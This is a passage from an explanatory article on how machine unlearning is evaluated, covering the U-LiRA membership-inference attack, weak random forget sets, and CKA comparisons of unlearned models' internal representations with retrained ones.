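where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $o$, the subscript $u$ marks the models that unlearned the example and $n$ those that never saw it. For the odd photograph, the two centres are 0 and −1.39. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the model gives 50% confidence, the probability is about 88%.

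Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of a 50,000-image collection. From each classifier they unlearned 40 random sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these models to fit the attack and the other half as its targets.

Before unlearning, both the ordinary attack and U-LiRA were right more than 85% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. U-LiRA's margin over the 50% expected from guessing was two to three times as large as the ordinary attack's. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the ordinary attack may be good enough for choosing a method, though not for telling people that their data is safe.

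Every method reduced the exposure of some forgotten images and increased that of others. With one method, unlearning also raised U-LiRA's confidence that the remaining training images had been used in training, for nearly 70% of them. This is probably because many methods train further on the retain set and so fit it more closely. Fulfilling one person's unlearning request can therefore make it easier to tell that someone else's record was in the data.

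### Too little removal or too much

A successful attack of this kind doesn't always mean that knowledge remains. Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and replies plus 300 special ones: 100 random strings, 100 containing personal details such as a salary, and 100 giving false answers. They then unlearned each special group in turn. U-LiRA never fell below 80% on the personal details or the false answers.

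On the random strings, the attack was weakest after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning had started. The method had made the strings less probable than they would be under any model that had never seen them, so the attack could identify them even though the model had not relearned them. This is a failure if a person's record should leave no trace, but a test for leftover knowledge should not count it as one.

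Stopping unlearning at the right moment for each example doesn't solve this. The researchers tried dropping each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, perhaps because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings, and U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

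U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and has similar data, which few real attackers would. It also needs many models for every example. The PaLM 2 experiment required 2,400 models and was possible only because the fine-tuning data was small. The attack also depends on the bell curves fitting well, so privacy isn't guaranteed if the attack fails. U-LiRA works as a benchmark for unlearning methods, but a company could hardly run it after each deletion request.

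### Forget sets that barely matter

Matching the retrained model is evidence of unlearning only if the retrained model differs from the original. When the forget set is chosen at random, the two may hardly differ. Suppose a classifier labels all its training images correctly and 95% of new ones. If the forget set is a random 1,000 of the training images, the original model labels all 1,000 correctly and the retrained model about 950, because what it learns from the remaining images also applies to most of the forgotten ones. A method that leaves the original model unchanged would therefore score within about five percentage points of the retrained model.

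*Challenging Forgets* (2024) objects that evaluations have mostly used random forget sets. It proposes searching for the *worst-case forget set*, the part of the training data whose influence is hardest to remove. Success on that set is much stronger evidence that a method works than success on a random set. But nobody may ever ask for such a set to be removed, so this stress test doesn't estimate how a typical request would turn out. Random sets would also average away some faults of unlearning methods that appear only on forget sets chosen for a particular characteristic.

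The image-and-text benchmark has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues combine several scores into one measure of forgetting, which is 0.687 before any unlearning and 0.696 for the model trained without the target facts. The ten unlearning methods range from 0.684 to 0.781. One part of the measure is the largest gap between a model's truth ratios and those of a retrained reference, as in TOFU's forget quality. That gap is 0.14 before unlearning and 0.15 for the model that never had the facts, so a model that had unlearned nothing would appear to match the target. This is hard to reconcile with the same test's 0.99 faithfulness score elsewhere in the paper, unless the models tested there had learned the facts more thoroughly.

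A tester can guard against this by reporting scores for both the original and the retrained model. If the two scores are close, the benchmark can't show whether a method removed anything.

### Comparing what happens inside

All these comparisons use a model's outputs. A method could match a retrained model's outputs by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into predictions, and leaving the earlier layers as they were. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) checks for this by comparing the vectors that reach the last layer with those of retrained models.

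They can't compare the vectors number by number, because two models may arrange the same information differently. Instead they use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let each row of a matrix $X$ be one model's vector for an image, and each row of $Y$ another model's vector for the same image. The products $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are then tables of how similar each model finds every pair of images, and

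$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

measures how well the two tables agree. It is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Retraining is partly random, so Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models without the forgotten class of images, and an eleventh to show what a perfect result would look like. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The last two columns show the average CKA with the ten reference models.

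| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Membership attack | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.7% | 81.1% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained (the eleventh) | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0% | 4.9% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 10.8% | 0.627 | 0.915 |

All four methods reach zero accuracy on the forgotten class, but none comes close to the retrained model's CKA of 0.800. Even POUR-P, which was designed with internal vectors in mind, reaches only 0.627. The paper concludes that output scores overestimate success.

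SSD fits that conclusion best. Its vectors for the forgotten class have a CKA similarity of 0.603 to a retrained model's, barely higher than before unlearning, so much of the original structure could still be there. SCRUB and Amnesiac are further from the retrained models than the original model was. Amnesiac's score of 0.087 looks more like damage than retained information, but CKA alone can't distinguish the two.

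The outputs also gave reason for doubt. SSD and Amnesiac have membership scores under 5%, far below the retrained model's 26.3%, so both overshot. The paper rates them highly on this measure because it counts a lower score as better. A tester who compared outputs with the retrained model's, instead of looking for the lowest score, would have noticed a problem without examining the model's internals.

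Yong and colleagues also checked the direction in which unlearning moves the average vector. For the forgotten class, SCRUB moves it in nearly the same direction as retraining does, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For the other classes, the similarity is −0.28. The eleventh retrained model reaches only 0.54 for those classes, so retraining sets a much less definite direction for them. Still, the negative value means that SCRUB moved the vectors for these images, which it should have left alone, in roughly the wrong direction.

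### Whether leftover structure is usable

The paper proves that two models can give identical outputs for every image and still differ inside. For example, if you multiply one number in every internal vector by ten and divide the weight that the last layer gives it by ten, no prediction changes, but CKA with the old vectors generally falls. The theorem supports the claim that output tests can miss internal differences, but it also means that an internal difference needn't involve any knowledge of the forgotten class.

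To test whether the difference matters in practice, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten class and counted the passes it took for accuracy to recover to 90%. They report that the mismatches make recovery faster. This suggests that at least some of the models retained usable knowledge of the class, though the fine-tuning itself used examples of that class. Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because they fine-tuned on the retain set alone and used a retrained classifier as a control.

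Internal tests can also err in the other direction, by missing knowledge that a model still has. Chen and colleagues tried to recover the target facts from two middle layers of their models and converted the results to a forgetting score, where 1 means that nothing was recoverable. The model that had trained on the facts and never unlearned them scored 0.993 and 0.996, slightly higher than the model trained without them, which scored 0.984 and 0.993. Similarly, Dorna and colleagues found that every metric was low and showed no clear trend at a middle layer of their Llama model. Both groups left these results out of their rankings of metrics, but Chen and colleagues still counted theirs towards the robustness scores of the unlearning methods. If a developer ran the same test on an unlearned model and found nothing, that would not be evidence of removal, because the test also finds nothing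 in a model that still has the facts.
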